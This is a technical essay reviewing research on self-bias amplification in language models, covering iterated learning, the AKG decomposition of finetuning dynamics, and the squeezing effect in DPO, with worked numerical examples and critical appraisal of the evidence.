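Their Proposition 2 treats a draw from this distribution as finding the most probable rule and then generating an example from it. But this distribution sums over every rule, weighted by its posterior probability. Drawing from it at temperature 1 is therefore equivalent to drawing a rule from the posterior and then generating an example from that rule, which is what a sampler does. Griffiths and Kalish state that their result for the examples also covers learners who average over rules. An ideal Bayesian language model would therefore return to its prior instead of exaggerating it.

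The two accounts agree when the examples leave almost no doubt about the rule, but then each generation nearly always keeps its predecessor's rule, and the prior has little effect on which rule it learns. A low temperature makes a model behave more like a maximizer, so whether a real model exaggerates its prior depends partly on how the developer samples from it.

### Rule inference and planted preferences

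Ren and colleagues first tested the theory on ACRE (Abstract Causal REasoning), a task where the model states its rule explicitly. Each example lists some objects and whether a light is on, off or undetermined. From these examples, the model infers a rule that classifies each object as turning the light on, not turning it on, or undetermined. Five objects allow 3⁵ = 243 possible rules. In each generation, the model inferred a rule from its predecessor's examples and then wrote new examples that followed it. The team used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral-8x7B.

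Over the generations, the model's uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero, and it fell faster at lower temperatures. To plant a bias, the team renamed one object "screen" and added a remark to the instructions about turning off the screen. They tried six prompts that varied the strength of the bias. When the initial examples came from a rule under which only one object turned on the light, five of the six prompts made the model nearly certain that the screen was "off". The bias spread less readily when four objects turned on the light, because the examples gave stronger evidence against it.

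These results show that a preference in the prompt can come to dominate a chain, but not that the chain exaggerated it. Each model needed at least one example before it could state a rule, so the team could not measure the prior. Falling uncertainty doesn't show exaggeration either, because a chain of samplers that passes on clear examples would also leave each learner nearly certain, while the rules across many chains would still follow the prior.

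A further experiment added an interaction phase. The team gave the model eight initial examples that fitted two rules, which differed only in the status of the screen. The target was the rule with the screen "off", so the planted preference was useful in this experiment. In *self-refine*, the model checked its own rule against the eight examples and revised it. In *hypothesis search*, an external program checked the rule. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a rule that fitted all eight examples and had the screen "off".

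| Model | Imitation only | Self-refine | Hypothesis search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 15% | 20% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0125) | 0% | 35% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10% | not reported | 30% |

Hypothesis search did best with every model. It raised the average number of examples that the final rule explained, out of eight, from 4.8–6.4 to 6.5–7.7, depending on the model. Imitation alone often preserved the preference but produced rules that didn't fit all the examples. With the newer GPT-3.5 version, 80% of runs ended with the screen "off", but none ended with a rule that also fitted all eight examples. With Mixtral, imitation alone produced "off" in 20% of runs, less than the one in three expected from picking among the three statuses at random. Self-refine gave mixed results. With Claude 3 Haiku, it cut the share of runs with the screen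 "off" from 90% to 60%. The experiment covered only 10 target rules, so the smaller differences mean little.

### Acronyms and the choice of filter

In the second task, the model sees 20 acronyms, each with the words it stands for, and writes 20 more without stating a rule. These become the examples for the next generation. An acronym counts as easy if it is also one of the 60,000 most frequent English words in a large corpus. The team expected a bias towards easy acronyms because language models tend to produce common words. They started the chains with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 easy acronyms out of 20.

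With imitation alone, the final share of easy acronyms was 44% in the condition that started with two and between 93% and 98% in the others. Averaged over the five conditions, it rose from 30% to 85%. The rise is large and consistent, but as with the screen, there is no measurement of the prior, so we can't tell whether the chains exceeded it. If the model would write 90% easy acronyms without any examples, a chain of samplers could produce a similar result.

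The team then showed the next generation only selected acronyms from a growing pool. When they selected hard ones, the final share of easy acronyms averaged 35%. In the reported figures, the share fell in only one of the five conditions and rose in three, although Ren and colleagues describe the final share as lower than at the start. The filter mostly stopped the bias from growing but did not reverse it. When the team selected easy acronyms and favoured long ones, the average length was 5.2 to 7.7 letters, compared with 4.0 to 4.4 when they favoured short ones. A filter can therefore steer one property while another continues to follow the model's preference.

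### From prompts to weight updates

The finetuning loss doesn't require the updated model to match a Bayesian posterior, but Ren and colleagues argue that the two methods are similar. Finetuning on a predecessor's examples makes those examples more probable, so it must implicitly favour rules that would generate them, as Bayesian learning does. This argument gives the direction of the update, but not how much weight the prior gets relative to the data. That weight depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and how soon training stops. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping departs from the theory.

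The model that each generation starts from also matters. If every generation restarts from the original model, each one has the original prior. In continual training, the prior changes from one generation to the next, and the convergence proof for samplers doesn't cover that case.

In their finetuning experiment, Ren and colleagues continually trained Llama-2-7B with on-policy DPO on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round, the model wrote several responses, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO used the best and worst as a pair. Responses grew much longer than those of the SFT model and of a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. When the team instructed the ranking model to prefer concise answers, length grew more slowly and the trained model still won most of its helpfulness comparisons. A much stronger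 demand for brevity clearly reduced helpfulness.

They take the growth in length as support for the theory, but a judge that favours long answers would lengthen responses whatever the model's initial preference, as a filter does. The effect of changing the judge's instructions shows that selection influenced the outcome. Showing that the model's own prior also contributed would require a run in which the judge's choices were unrelated to length.

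### A finetuning test over ten generations

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested iterated learning with weight updates on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, using a setup closer to the theory. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the team finetuned the original base model on them, so every learner began with the same prior. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

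Some tendencies grew steadily. The share of regular forms in a set of English verbs rose from 62% to 87%, as regular forms such as "wringed" replaced rare irregular ones such as "wrung". German and Turkish showed similar increases. Variety among the rarest quarter of sentence constructions fell to 32% of its initial level, while variety among the most frequent quarter fell only to 88%.

By contrast, compositionality, the extent to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose at first and then fell. In Llama-2, the team's measure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Accuracy on a separate test of generalization to new sentences rose from 34% to 39% before dropping to 21%. Mistral showed the same pattern. The loop would therefore have appeared to strengthen sentence structure if measured after three generations and to weaken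 it if measured after ten.

Guo and colleagues explain the pattern by two pressures already identified in human chains, the pressure for a language to be easy to learn and the pressure for it to communicate. The first pressure initially makes a language more systematic, but without the second, it goes on to remove distinctions that carry meaning. To test this, they kept only the 70% of passages that a larger model scored highest for conveying information clearly. Compositionality stayed at 0.48 in the tenth generation, compared with 0.33 when they kept a random 70%. Scoring with a model from a different family gave almost the same result, so the benefit doesn't seem to come from the scorer's preference for text like its own.

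They also started some chains from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar, to check whether the early rise was merely the removal of irregularities. Compositionality again rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33. The increase of 0.02 is too small to rule out that explanation. Chains with very different starting data finished at similar values, 0.31 and 0.33, and the outputs of runs with different seeds grew more alike over the generations. This convergence is evidence against pure drift, which would have scattered the results.

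That convergence is consistent with a shared prior, but selection could also have contributed. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, which favours common patterns even without a Bayesian learner. At a temperature of 0.5, compositionality peaked in the second generation and ended at 0.24, while at 1.0 it peaked in the fourth and ended at 0.37. Guo and colleagues interpret low temperature as a tighter limit on what passes between generations. In the theory for samplers, however, such a limit changes only how fast the chain converges, whereas low-temperature sampling also changes what it converges to. Ten generations are too few to tell these effects apart, because the chains at different temperatures may be converging to the same result at different speeds.

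## What one supervised training step does to other responses

Finetuning changes a model's parameters in many small steps, each with side effects on other responses and prompts. The Bayesian account leaves out these steps and treats each generation as a learner that infers a rule. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) analyses the side effects with the *AKG decomposition*, a formula that Ren and others first developed for image classifiers. It splits the effect of a step into three factors: normalization (A), similarity (K) and prediction gap (G).

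### The three factors

Suppose a model has to choose one of *V* options, such as the possible next tokens. It gives each option a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits *z* into probabilities:

$$\pi_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A developer now trains the model for one step, with learning rate η, on a prompt *x*ᵤ whose target is option *y*ᵤ. For any prompt *x*ₒ, the log-probabilities of the options change by approximately

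$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot|x_o)\approx-\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,G(x_u,y_u)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left, because the effect starts with G.

G is the gap between the model's prediction and the target. For the usual SFT loss, it equals π(· | *x*ᵤ) − *e*, where *e* has a 1 for the target option and a 0 for every other option. G is negative for the target and positive for the rest, so with the minus sign in front of the formula, the step raises the target and lowers the others. If the model already gives the target a probability of 99%, G is close to zero and the step changes very little.

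K measures how far a change made for one prompt carries over to another:

$$K(x_o,x_u)=\nabla_\theta z(x_o)\,\nabla_\theta z(x_u)^{\top}$$

Each gradient lists how strongly each logit responds to each of the model's parameters θ. If the same parameters control the logits for both prompts, K has large entries and training on one prompt changes the logits for the other. K has *V* rows and *V* columns, so it also shows how raising one option's logit affects the logits of other options. K measures how similar the model's gradients are for the two prompts, which often, but not necessarily, matches how similar a person would consider the prompts.

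The matrix A keeps the probabilities adding up to one. It equals *I* − 1πᵀ, where *I* is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. Multiplying by A takes each logit's change and subtracts the average change over all options, weighted by their current probabilities π. An option therefore loses probability whenever its logit rises by less than this average.

The formula follows from the chain rule. The log-probabilities depend on the logits, which gives A. The logits for both prompts depend on the parameters, which gives K. The step moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, and the loss depends on the logits for *x*ᵤ through G.

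### An example by hand

Our model writes long answers 60% of the time. Suppose half of these use bullet points and half are in prose, so 30% of all answers are bulleted, 30% are prose and 40% are short. For simplicity, we treat the three kinds as three options and train for one step on a bulleted answer, with a learning rate of 0.1. G is then (0.3 − 1, 0.3, 0.4), or (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4).

If the three kinds of answer share no parameters in the model, K is the identity matrix and leaves G unchanged. The logits change by +0.07, −0.03 and −0.04. Their weighted average is 0.3 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.04 = −0.004, and subtracting it gives changes in log-probability of +0.074, −0.026 and −0.036. Long prose answers become less probable, as do short ones.

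If the two kinds of long answer have a similarity of 0.8, the logit for prose falls by 0.03 because of its own gap but gains 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.056 from the increase for bulleted answers, a net rise of 0.026. The logit for bulleted answers rises by 0.046, and that for short answers falls by 0.04 as before. After subtracting the new average of 0.0056, long prose answers gain about 0.02 in log-probability, even though the step trained on a bulleted answer. The share of long answers rises from 60% to about 61.8%.

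The same similarity has the opposite effect later in training, as the last row of the table shows.

| | Long, bulleted (trained) | Long, prose | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Change in log-probability, no similarity | +0.074 | −0.026 | −0.036 |
| Change in log-probability, similarity 0.8 | +0.040 | +0.020 | −0.046 |
| Probability at a later stage | 70% | 20% | 10% |
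| Change in log-probability, similarity 0.8 | +0.004 | −0.006 | −0.020 |

At the later stage, the logit for prose still rises, by 0.004. But the bulleted answer now carries 70% of the weight in the average, so the average rises by nearly 0.010 and prose loses probability. If training continues until the bulleted answer is almost certain, every other answer to that prompt must eventually lose probability, however similar it is to the bulleted one.

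These figures are first-order approximations, with an error that grows roughly with the square of the learning rate. At a learning rate of 1 and with no similarity, the formula gives a rise from 30% to 63% for the bulleted answer, while the softmax function gives 55%. The three probabilities from the formula add up to 114%. Real finetuning uses small steps, so the error in each one is small, but tracking a whole run requires recalculating the factors as the model changes.

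### How stable the similarities are

G and A change predictably because they depend only on the model's current probabilities and the target. K depends on the whole network, and if it changed erratically, the effects of single steps wouldn't build up into a pattern. Ren assumes that the ranking of inputs by how much a step affects them stays fairly stable, so the inputs affected most at one point in training are still among the most affected later.

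He checked this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. One training step on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for a 0. Over about 1,000 passes through the data, the overall size of K changed a great deal, but the ranking of which digits affected each other most stayed relatively stable after the first 30 or so passes. The small effects therefore accumulated, and partway through training the network's predictions visibly mixed up similar digits. The mixing faded as the network converged, presumably because the data also contained correctly labelled 9s, and training on them counteracted the effect of the 4s.

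For language models, the assumption is based mostly on the general observation that finetuning only slightly changes a pretrained network's internal features. Ren is less certain that the analysis is useful when those features change substantially. He also leaves out momentum, which common optimizers such as Adam use and which carries the effect of one example into later updates.

### From one choice to a whole response

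A response is a sequence of choices, and each choice depends on the tokens before it. If the model generated those earlier tokens itself during training, a step could change the context as well as the prediction, and the simple formula wouldn't apply. SFT avoids this through *teacher forcing*. The model predicts each token from the prompt and the dataset's own earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself, while a *causal mask* prevents it from using later ones. With the contexts fixed, the formula holds at every position. For position *m* of an observed response, after one step on a response of *L* tokens, it becomes

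$$[\Delta\log\pi]_m\approx-\eta\sum_{l=1}^{L}A_m\,K_{m,l}\,G_l$$

Every token of the trained response contributes to the change at every position of the observed one, so two 200-token answers involve 40,000 token pairs. The change in the observed response's log-probability is the sum of the changes in its tokens' log-probabilities. Because K now compares one prompt and partial response with another, the formula can describe how learning one answer changes the probability of a different answer to the same prompt.

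*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which studies models that refuse harmless requests, avoids this complexity by applying the formula only to the first token of the response, where the version for a single choice holds directly. That may work for refusals, which are often recognizable from their opening words, but it would miss a trait such as length, which develops over the whole response.

Under teacher forcing, token probabilities sum to one at each position separately. Two answers to the same prompt therefore compete directly only up to the point where their wording diverges. After that, each token competes with the alternatives in its own context, so both complete answers can become more probable for a long time without using up the available probability.

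### What happened to 14 kinds of response

Ren and Sutherland tested the account by recording how the probabilities of fixed responses changed during SFT. According to Ren's thesis, they drew 5,000 training examples each from Anthropic-HH, in which people had marked the better of two replies in a conversation, and UltraFeedback, which contains similar pairs. They trained four sizes of Pythia (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two of Qwen1.5 (0.5 and 1.8 billion) on the chosen replies only.

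A model could give any of an astronomical number of responses to a prompt, so the team selected 500 of the training prompts and tracked 14 types of response to each. This is a *probing set*, a collection of fixed prompts and responses whose probabilities a researcher records throughout training. Nine of the types were replies to the prompt or rewritten versions of them:

- the model's own answer from before finetuning
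- the chosen reply, with three rewritten versions
- the rejected reply, with three rewritten versions

Each set of rewrites contained one free rephrasing by the original model and two versions by ChatGPT, one with the same meaning in different words and one with the same format but a different meaning. Three other types of response were fluent English that didn't answer the prompt: the chosen reply to another training prompt, the chosen reply to a test-set prompt, and an unrelated sentence written by ChatGPT. The last two types were ungrammatical strings, such as the words of the chosen reply in random order.

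Averaged over the 500 prompts, the log-probabilities followed a few distinct patterns.

| Response | Course during SFT | Explanation from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen reply to the prompt | Rises throughout | Training raises it directly |
| Rewritten versions of the chosen reply | Rise, then fall | Similarity pulls them up until normalization outweighs it |
| Chosen replies to test prompts | Rise, then fall | The same, with a weaker pull |
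| Unrelated English sentences | Rise, then fall, usually starting to fall earlier | The same, with a still weaker pull |
| Chosen replies to other training prompts | Rise throughout, but more slowly than the prompt's own reply | Similarity pulls them up, and training also raises them under their own prompts |
| Ungrammatical strings | Fall throughout | Similarity is too weak to offset normalization |

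Ren attributes the rise and fall to two opposing effects. Early in training, the gap G is large and pulls up the probability of every response that resembles the trained reply. As the gap closes, this pull weakens until it no longer offsets the downward pressure from normalization. In the worked example, the downward pressure comes from the same gap and also shrinks, but more slowly than the pull, because the trained answer takes up a growing share of the average. Either way, the turning point should come earlier for less similar responses, and the comparison between test replies and unrelated sentences supports this. The test replies were answers in the same helpful tone as the training data, and their probabilities generally held up for longer.

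The shuffled replies, which serve as a control, contain the same words as the trained reply but became less probable from the start. Shared vocabulary therefore isn't enough to produce the rise. The words also have to occur in a context that the model processes in a similar way.

Early in training, SFT also raised the probability of rejected replies, although the model never trained on them. Training therefore also strengthens responses that a filter would discard, when they resemble the ones it keeps. Suppose a filter removes every answer longer than 500 words. If the remaining answers share the structure and tone of the discarded ones, the first training steps could also make 600-word answers more probable. Whether those answers later become less probable depends on how long the developer trains. Ren gives this early, indiscriminate rise as one reason SFT alone may not align a model with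 people's preferences.

The trends were consistent across the six models, but all six are small by current standards. The explanation can also be adjusted somewhat to fit the results, because the team inferred each response's similarity to the trained reply from how well it suited the prompt and how much it resembled that reply in form. Calculating K for the pairs and predicting each turning point in advance would test the explanation more strictly.

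### How answers spread to other prompts

The least expected of these results is that replies to other training prompts steadily became more probable, since a reply about removing cigarette smoke from a room doesn't answer a question about Thanksgiving. The model had trained on those exact replies under their own prompts, and through K, part of that training carried over to a prompt where they didn't belong. This happened repeatedly, so their probability kept rising. A helpful tone doesn't explain the rise, because the test replies, which the model hadn't trained on, shared that tone and still became less probable in the later stages.

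Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain one kind of hallucination, in which a model answers question A with phrases or facts that it learned for question B. In Ren's example, a model asked for Python code to calculate an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, imports a function called "fscore" from a well-known library that has no such function. People use that word in forum discussions of the topic, so the model may have carried it over from those discussions into code. The effect should be strongest between similar prompts, and Ren suggests that a more explicit prompt might reduce it.

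The experiment supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. It shows that misplaced replies gain log-probability, but Ren and Sutherland didn't count hallucinations before and after training. A complete reply to the wrong question can become a million times more probable and still almost never appear. Fragments are a more plausible source of hallucinations, because a phrase of three or four tokens starts with a much higher probability than a reply of 200. A stylistic habit spreads even more easily than a phrase, since it fits almost any prompt.

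### What the formula implies for a model's own output

The formula offers an explanation of how self-bias could grow when a model is trained on its own output. This explanation is deduced from the formula, not from an experiment. Ren and Sutherland trained on fixed datasets of replies, not on fresh samples from the model. According to Ren, the amplification reported in the earlier paper on iterated learning motivated the analysis of finetuning, but learning dynamics were not central to that paper.

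Suppose that the training responses to a prompt come from a distribution *q*. Each response *y* produces a gap of π − *e*ᵧ, where *e*ᵧ has its 1 at *y*. The average gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[G]=\sum_y q(y)\,(\pi-e_y)=\pi-q$$

For unselected samples at temperature 1, *q* equals π and the average gap is zero, in line with the zero-average gradient.

Selection makes *q* different from π. The filter from the earlier example, which keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as short ones, raises the share of long answers from 60% to 64.3%. The average gap is then −0.043 for long answers and +0.043 for short ones, so training pushes the model towards long answers. Individual responses have a much larger effect, with a gap for long answers of −0.4 if the response is long and +0.6 if it is short. These individual gaps largely cancel over many examples because their signs differ, while the average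 push accumulates. If all examples act equally on the same logit, the consistent part of the push after *N* examples is 0.043*N*, and the random part is typically about 0.48√*N*. The two are equal at around 125 examples, and by 5,000 the consistent part is more than six times the random part.

This sum affects each prompt through K. Over one pass through the data, the change for a given prompt combines the push from its own example with the pushes from all the others, each multiplied by its similarity to that prompt. Suppose a prompt has a similarity of 1 with itself and only 0.01 with each of 5,000 other prompts. The others together contribute 5,000 × 0.01 × 0.043, or about 2.1, towards length, while the prompt's own example contributes at most 0.6 in either direction. So even if that example is short, the model becomes more likely to give a long answer to the prompt.

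Content specific to one answer does not build up in the same sum. The name of a city or the steps of a proof may occur in one answer out of 5,000, and the updates from the other answers act on other tokens. The sum strengthens a feature only if it recurs across many answers and selection favours it in most of them. Length, tone, formatting and stock phrases easily meet the first condition, which may be why self-training would affect a model's style more than its knowledge of any one subject.

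Ren's work on image classifiers shows this kind of addition. He trained a small network on points from three overlapping groups, including some whose labels contradicted their position. For these points, the network's prediction first moved towards the label their neighbours suggested, and only later towards their own. The neighbours dominated at first because there were many of them, but their influence faded as the network's predictions for them approached their labels.

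The same order of learning can help a second model. In a test on photographs with a fifth of the training labels wrong, a network trained directly on the labels reached 30.5% accuracy. Another network reached 40.8% when trained on the predictions of an early-stopped first network, averaged over the course of that first network's training. The first network had learned the common pattern before it memorized the individual errors, so its predictions mostly reflected the pattern, which was correct in that test. If a language model's answers share a needless habit, a successor trained on them could learn the habit just as reliably, and the rare answers without it would be the exceptions.

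A fixed dataset limits how far this can go within one generation, because the gap closes as π approaches *q*. Prompts outside the dataset, however, have no *q* for π to approach. With the handwritten digits, correctly labelled examples eventually undid the confusion between 4 and 9. A prompt that never appears in training has no examples of its own to undo the effects of training on other prompts, so a habit could shift further there than on the training prompts.

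SFT alone doesn't concentrate a model's probabilities. Ren writes that positive gradients, unlike those from rejected responses, "scatter", meaning that each trained response raises the probability of only itself and nearby responses. He demonstrated this with a small model that had a 16-token vocabulary and predicted each token from the previous one. Training it on random sequences made its predictions flatter. But he had drawn the sequences uniformly, and when *q* is uniform, the gap π − *q* flattens predictions anyway.

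The weakest assumption in the deduction above is that every prompt passes on the push towards length in the same direction. Ren's analysis likewise relies mostly on the overall size of K, not its sign. But K is a full table of numbers, some of which can be negative, so it can change the direction of a push as well as weaken it. In related work on image classification, Ren and others found pairs of training examples where learning one reduced the model's confidence on the other. If proofs and factual questions formed such a pair in our model, selecting longer proofs would make its factual answers shorter. Because K depends on the similarity of gradients, not of meanings, a step could also shift a trait that the training text doesn't visibly contain, as in *subliminal learning*, where a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

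## How training against rejected responses strengthens the model's favourites

SFT only raises the probability of the responses it trains on. Preference training also lowers the probability of responses that a person or a judge rejected, and other responses must gain what these lose. Ren and Sutherland show that in a simple model, the response that was already the most probable always gains probability, even if nobody chose it, and may also take some from responses that nobody rejected. They call this the *squeezing effect*.

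### The two forces in DPO

The DPO loss contains the log-probabilities of a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻, so each training step exerts two forces. For a response of one token, the AKG decomposition becomes

$$\Delta\log\pi\approx-\eta\,A\,(K^{+}G^{+}-K^{-}G^{-})$$

$$G^{+}=\beta(1-a)(\pi-e_{y^+}),\qquad G^{-}=\beta(1-a)(\pi-e_{y^-})$$

K⁺ measures how similar the observed response is to the chosen one, and K⁻ does the same for the rejected one. G⁺ is the gap from SFT multiplied by β(1 − *a*), and it raises the probability of the chosen response and others like it. G⁻ has the same form but enters with the opposite sign, so it lowers the probability of the rejected response and others like it.

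The factor β(1 − *a*) shrinks as training separates the pair, which weakens both forces. Here *a* = σ(β*m*), where *m* is how much the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses has grown since the start of training. Initially, *m* is zero and *a* is 0.5. If β is 0.1, the factor starts at 0.05 and falls to a fifth of that when *m* reaches about 22. If β is 0.5, it starts at 0.25 and falls to a fifth of that when *m* reaches about 4.4. A larger β therefore makes the forces stronger at first but weakens them at a smaller *m*.

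Because *m* measures change since the start of training, the factor does not depend on how likely the rejected response was initially. A rejected response that the model would almost never write still gets the full initial weight. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, finds that the factor often fails to suppress the force from such responses.

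### Why pushing one response down raises the favourite

Suppose a model opens its response with a compliment on the user's question 60% of the time, a direct answer 30% of the time and a joke 10% of the time. A developer trains it for one step against the joke, and for now there is no chosen response. As in Ren and Sutherland's proof, training changes only the last layer, which turns the network's fixed internal features into logits.

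An SFT step on the joke would change the logits by −*s*(π − *e*), where *s* is the learning rate multiplied by the squared length of the feature vector. A step against the joke reverses the sign:

$$z_i'=z_i+s\,\pi_i\quad\text{for every other option},\qquad z_y'=z_y-s\,(1-\pi_y)\quad\text{for the rejected option } y$$

The rejected option's logit falls, and each other option's logit rises in proportion to its own current probability. With *s* = 1, the compliment's logit rises by 0.6, the direct answer's rises by 0.3, and the joke's falls by 0.9. Multiplying each probability by the exponential of its logit's change gives 1.093, 0.405 and 0.041. Dividing these by their sum, 1.539, gives new probabilities of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.03.

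The direct answer has lost nearly 4 percentage points, although nothing penalized it. The compliment has gained 11 points, about a third of them from the direct answer.

Ren gives an intuition for this result. A model can make an option less probable by lowering its logit or by raising the others, which enlarges the softmax denominator. The exponential function gets steeper as its input grows, so raising the largest logit enlarges the denominator most.

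As in SFT, an option gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the weighted average. For a small step against the rejected option, that condition is

$$\pi_i>\sum_j\pi_j^2-\pi_y$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.46 − 0.10 = 0.36, which lies between the probabilities of the direct answer and the compliment. The most likely option other than the rejected one always gains, whatever the step size, because no other logit rises by more. The rest may gain or lose. A peaked distribution makes the condition harder to meet because its sum of squares is large. Subtracting π*ᵧ* makes it easier to meet, but has little effect if the rejected option was already unlikely.

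The table gives the exact result of one step with *s* = 1 from different starting points. In each of the first three rows, the compliment is twice as likely as the direct answer.

| Before (compliment, direct answer, rejected joke) | After | Relative change for the direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 40% | 56%, 23%, 21% | +15% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 71%, 26%, 3% | −12% |
| 66%, 33%, 1% | 73%, 26%, 0.2% | −20% |
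| 45%, 45%, 10% | 49%, 49%, 3% | +8% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 92%, 6%, 2% | −43% |

In the third row, the compliment gains more than seven percentage points. The joke can lose at most one, so almost all of that gain comes from the direct answer.

A training step against a response grows as the response becomes less likely, unlike an SFT step, which shrinks as its target becomes more likely. The downward push on the rejected logit is proportional to 1 − π*ᵧ*, which approaches its maximum as the response's probability approaches zero. In DPO, only the factor β(1 − *a*) counteracts this growth. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) therefore proposes weakening the push when the rejected response is already extremely unlikely, since pushing it down further adds little information about the preference.

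Ren and Sutherland illustrated the effect with a 50-class model. When all the classes were about equally likely, a training step against one class spread its probability evenly over the others. They then gave the model high confidence in classes 5 to 11 and trained against class 11, the most likely one. Most of class 11's lost probability went to classes 6, 9 and 10, and the unlikely classes hardly changed. When they trained against a class with a probability of about 0.00001, class 11 rose sharply and every other class fell, including 6, 9 and 10. The pattern was clearer with 1,000 classes, though they suggest a larger effective step size might be the reason. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, most of them very unlikely in any given context.

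### What happens to the probabilities in real models

In prolonged DPO on fixed datasets, the chosen and rejected responses both become less probable. Several research groups had reported this before Ren and Sutherland observed it in the Pythia and Qwen models they had used to study SFT. Their datasets were *off-policy*, meaning that people or other models had written the responses. The rejected responses lost probability faster than the chosen ones, so the gap between them kept widening and the loss kept falling.

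The probabilities of rewritten versions of the replies, which the models never trained on, changed as similarity predicts. Versions of the rejected reply fell faster than versions of the chosen one, but more slowly than the rejected reply itself. Versions of the chosen reply fell faster than the chosen reply, whose decline was slowed because training directly pushed its probability up. But similarity doesn't explain why every type of response in the probing set fell, including strings of random words that resembled neither reply. When DPO followed ten epochs of SFT, these strings lost probability much faster than they had during SFT at a similar learning rate.

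To find out where the probability went, the team recorded the log-probability of the token that the model currently ranked highest at each position in the chosen replies, whether or not it was the token in the reply. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs. For a reply of 100 tokens, that would mean the typical probability of the top-ranked token rose from about 32% to 53%. The log-probability of the chosen reply had risen less during SFT, from −130 to −90, although the model was training on it directly. Ren found a similar increase for the top-ranked tokens when he used random words as the preceding text instead of the chosen reply.

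The timing also fits the squeezing effect. Once DPO began, the probability of other responses fell faster in models that had gone through more SFT and so had more peaked predictions. Some of the trained models also got stuck repeating themselves. In one of Ren's examples, advice on exercising the calves turned into a long series of questions that all began with "What if it makes you".

These measurements show that probability concentrates on the top-ranked tokens. They are less direct evidence that it concentrates on the tokens the model favoured before training, because the team identified the top-ranked token afresh at each measurement. The sum could still rise if a different token became top-ranked halfway through training. Tracking the tokens that ranked highest before DPO throughout training would show whether probability concentrates on them.

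### From sharper predictions to a stronger habit

Ren and Sutherland write that this concentration "could also be understood as a special type of self-bias amplifying", and expect worse consequences when developers repeat such training over several generations. This is an interpretation, because they did not measure whether any style, opinion or other habit became more common in their models' output.

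Sharper predictions don't necessarily strengthen a habit. In a 200-token answer, most top-ranked tokens complete a word or a familiar phrase, and greater confidence in them doesn't change the answer's length or the opinions in it. Whether the answer opens with a compliment depends on a choice at one position, so the sum over all positions could rise by 50 while the share of answers with a compliment stayed at 60%.

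When a habit does depend on a few such choices, squeezing would affect it much as a low sampling temperature does, strengthening a habit the model already favours and weakening one it shows only occasionally. If the compliment had been the 30% option and the direct answer the 60% one, the same training step against the joke would have made compliments rarer.

Which answers people prefer also affects the result. If they usually reject answers with compliments, DPO directly makes compliments less likely, and this could easily outweigh any indirect boost compliments get when other openings are rejected. A test of amplification would therefore use pairs in which chosen and rejected answers show the habit equally often, then sample answers before and after DPO and count how many show it.

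### Whether the chosen response cancels the effect

The derivation above leaves out the chosen response, which DPO always trains on together with the rejected one. If the model chooses between the two in the same context, and both forces are equally strong, the combined push on the logits is proportional to

$$(e_{y^+}-\pi)-(e_{y^-}-\pi)=e_{y^+}-e_{y^-}$$

The probabilities π cancel, which removes the squeezing effect, so only the logits of the chosen and rejected options change. If the developer chooses the direct answer and rejects the joke, one step with *s* = 1 moves the direct answer from 30% to 56%, the joke from 10% to 3%, and the compliment from 60% to 41%. The compliment loses 19 points, whereas it gained 11 when the step had only a rejected response.

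Ren accepts this calculation but points out that it conflicts with DPO in practice, where squeezing persists. He says Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) noted the same discrepancy in *Unintentional Unalignment* and argued that a one-step analysis cannot capture the full course of training.

His explanation starts from the fact that the two responses soon have different contexts. If one begins "I think" and the other "I don't believe", then "think" and "don't" have the same context, and the probabilities cancel there. After that, the downward force on a token of the rejected response no longer has an upward force in exactly the same context to offset it. Similar contexts still provide a partial offset. If the two contexts have a similarity of 0.8 and the model makes nearly the same predictions in both, about 80% of the squeezing would still cancel.

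Ren's second argument is that small downward pushes from thousands of rejected replies to other prompts can together outweigh the strong lift a chosen reply gets from its own training step. Upward forces raise many different continuations, since most prompts have several good answers, while downward forces all move probability to the same few favourites. Ren leaves out the effect of chosen replies to other prompts because he considers it local. This is a weak point, since in his own SFT experiment, training on replies to other prompts had a lasting effect.

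To test whether squeezing still happens when the two kinds of training are combined, he extended his experiment with the 16-token vocabulary by training the small model towards one set of random sequences and against another, with equal lengths and step sizes. Training only towards random sequences had flattened the model's predictions, but training on both sets made them noticeably more peaked.

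The result shows that paired forces can concentrate probability, but not that squeezing is the cause. Because Ren drew both sets uniformly, their average effects cancel, leaving only chance differences between them. These differences move the logits apart at random, which alone tends to make predictions more peaked. Ren also notes that the most likely token sometimes changed during training, which fits a random process at least as well as steady reinforcement of the original favourite. Repeating the experiment with many random seeds and counting how often the original favourite gained probability would distinguish the two explanations.

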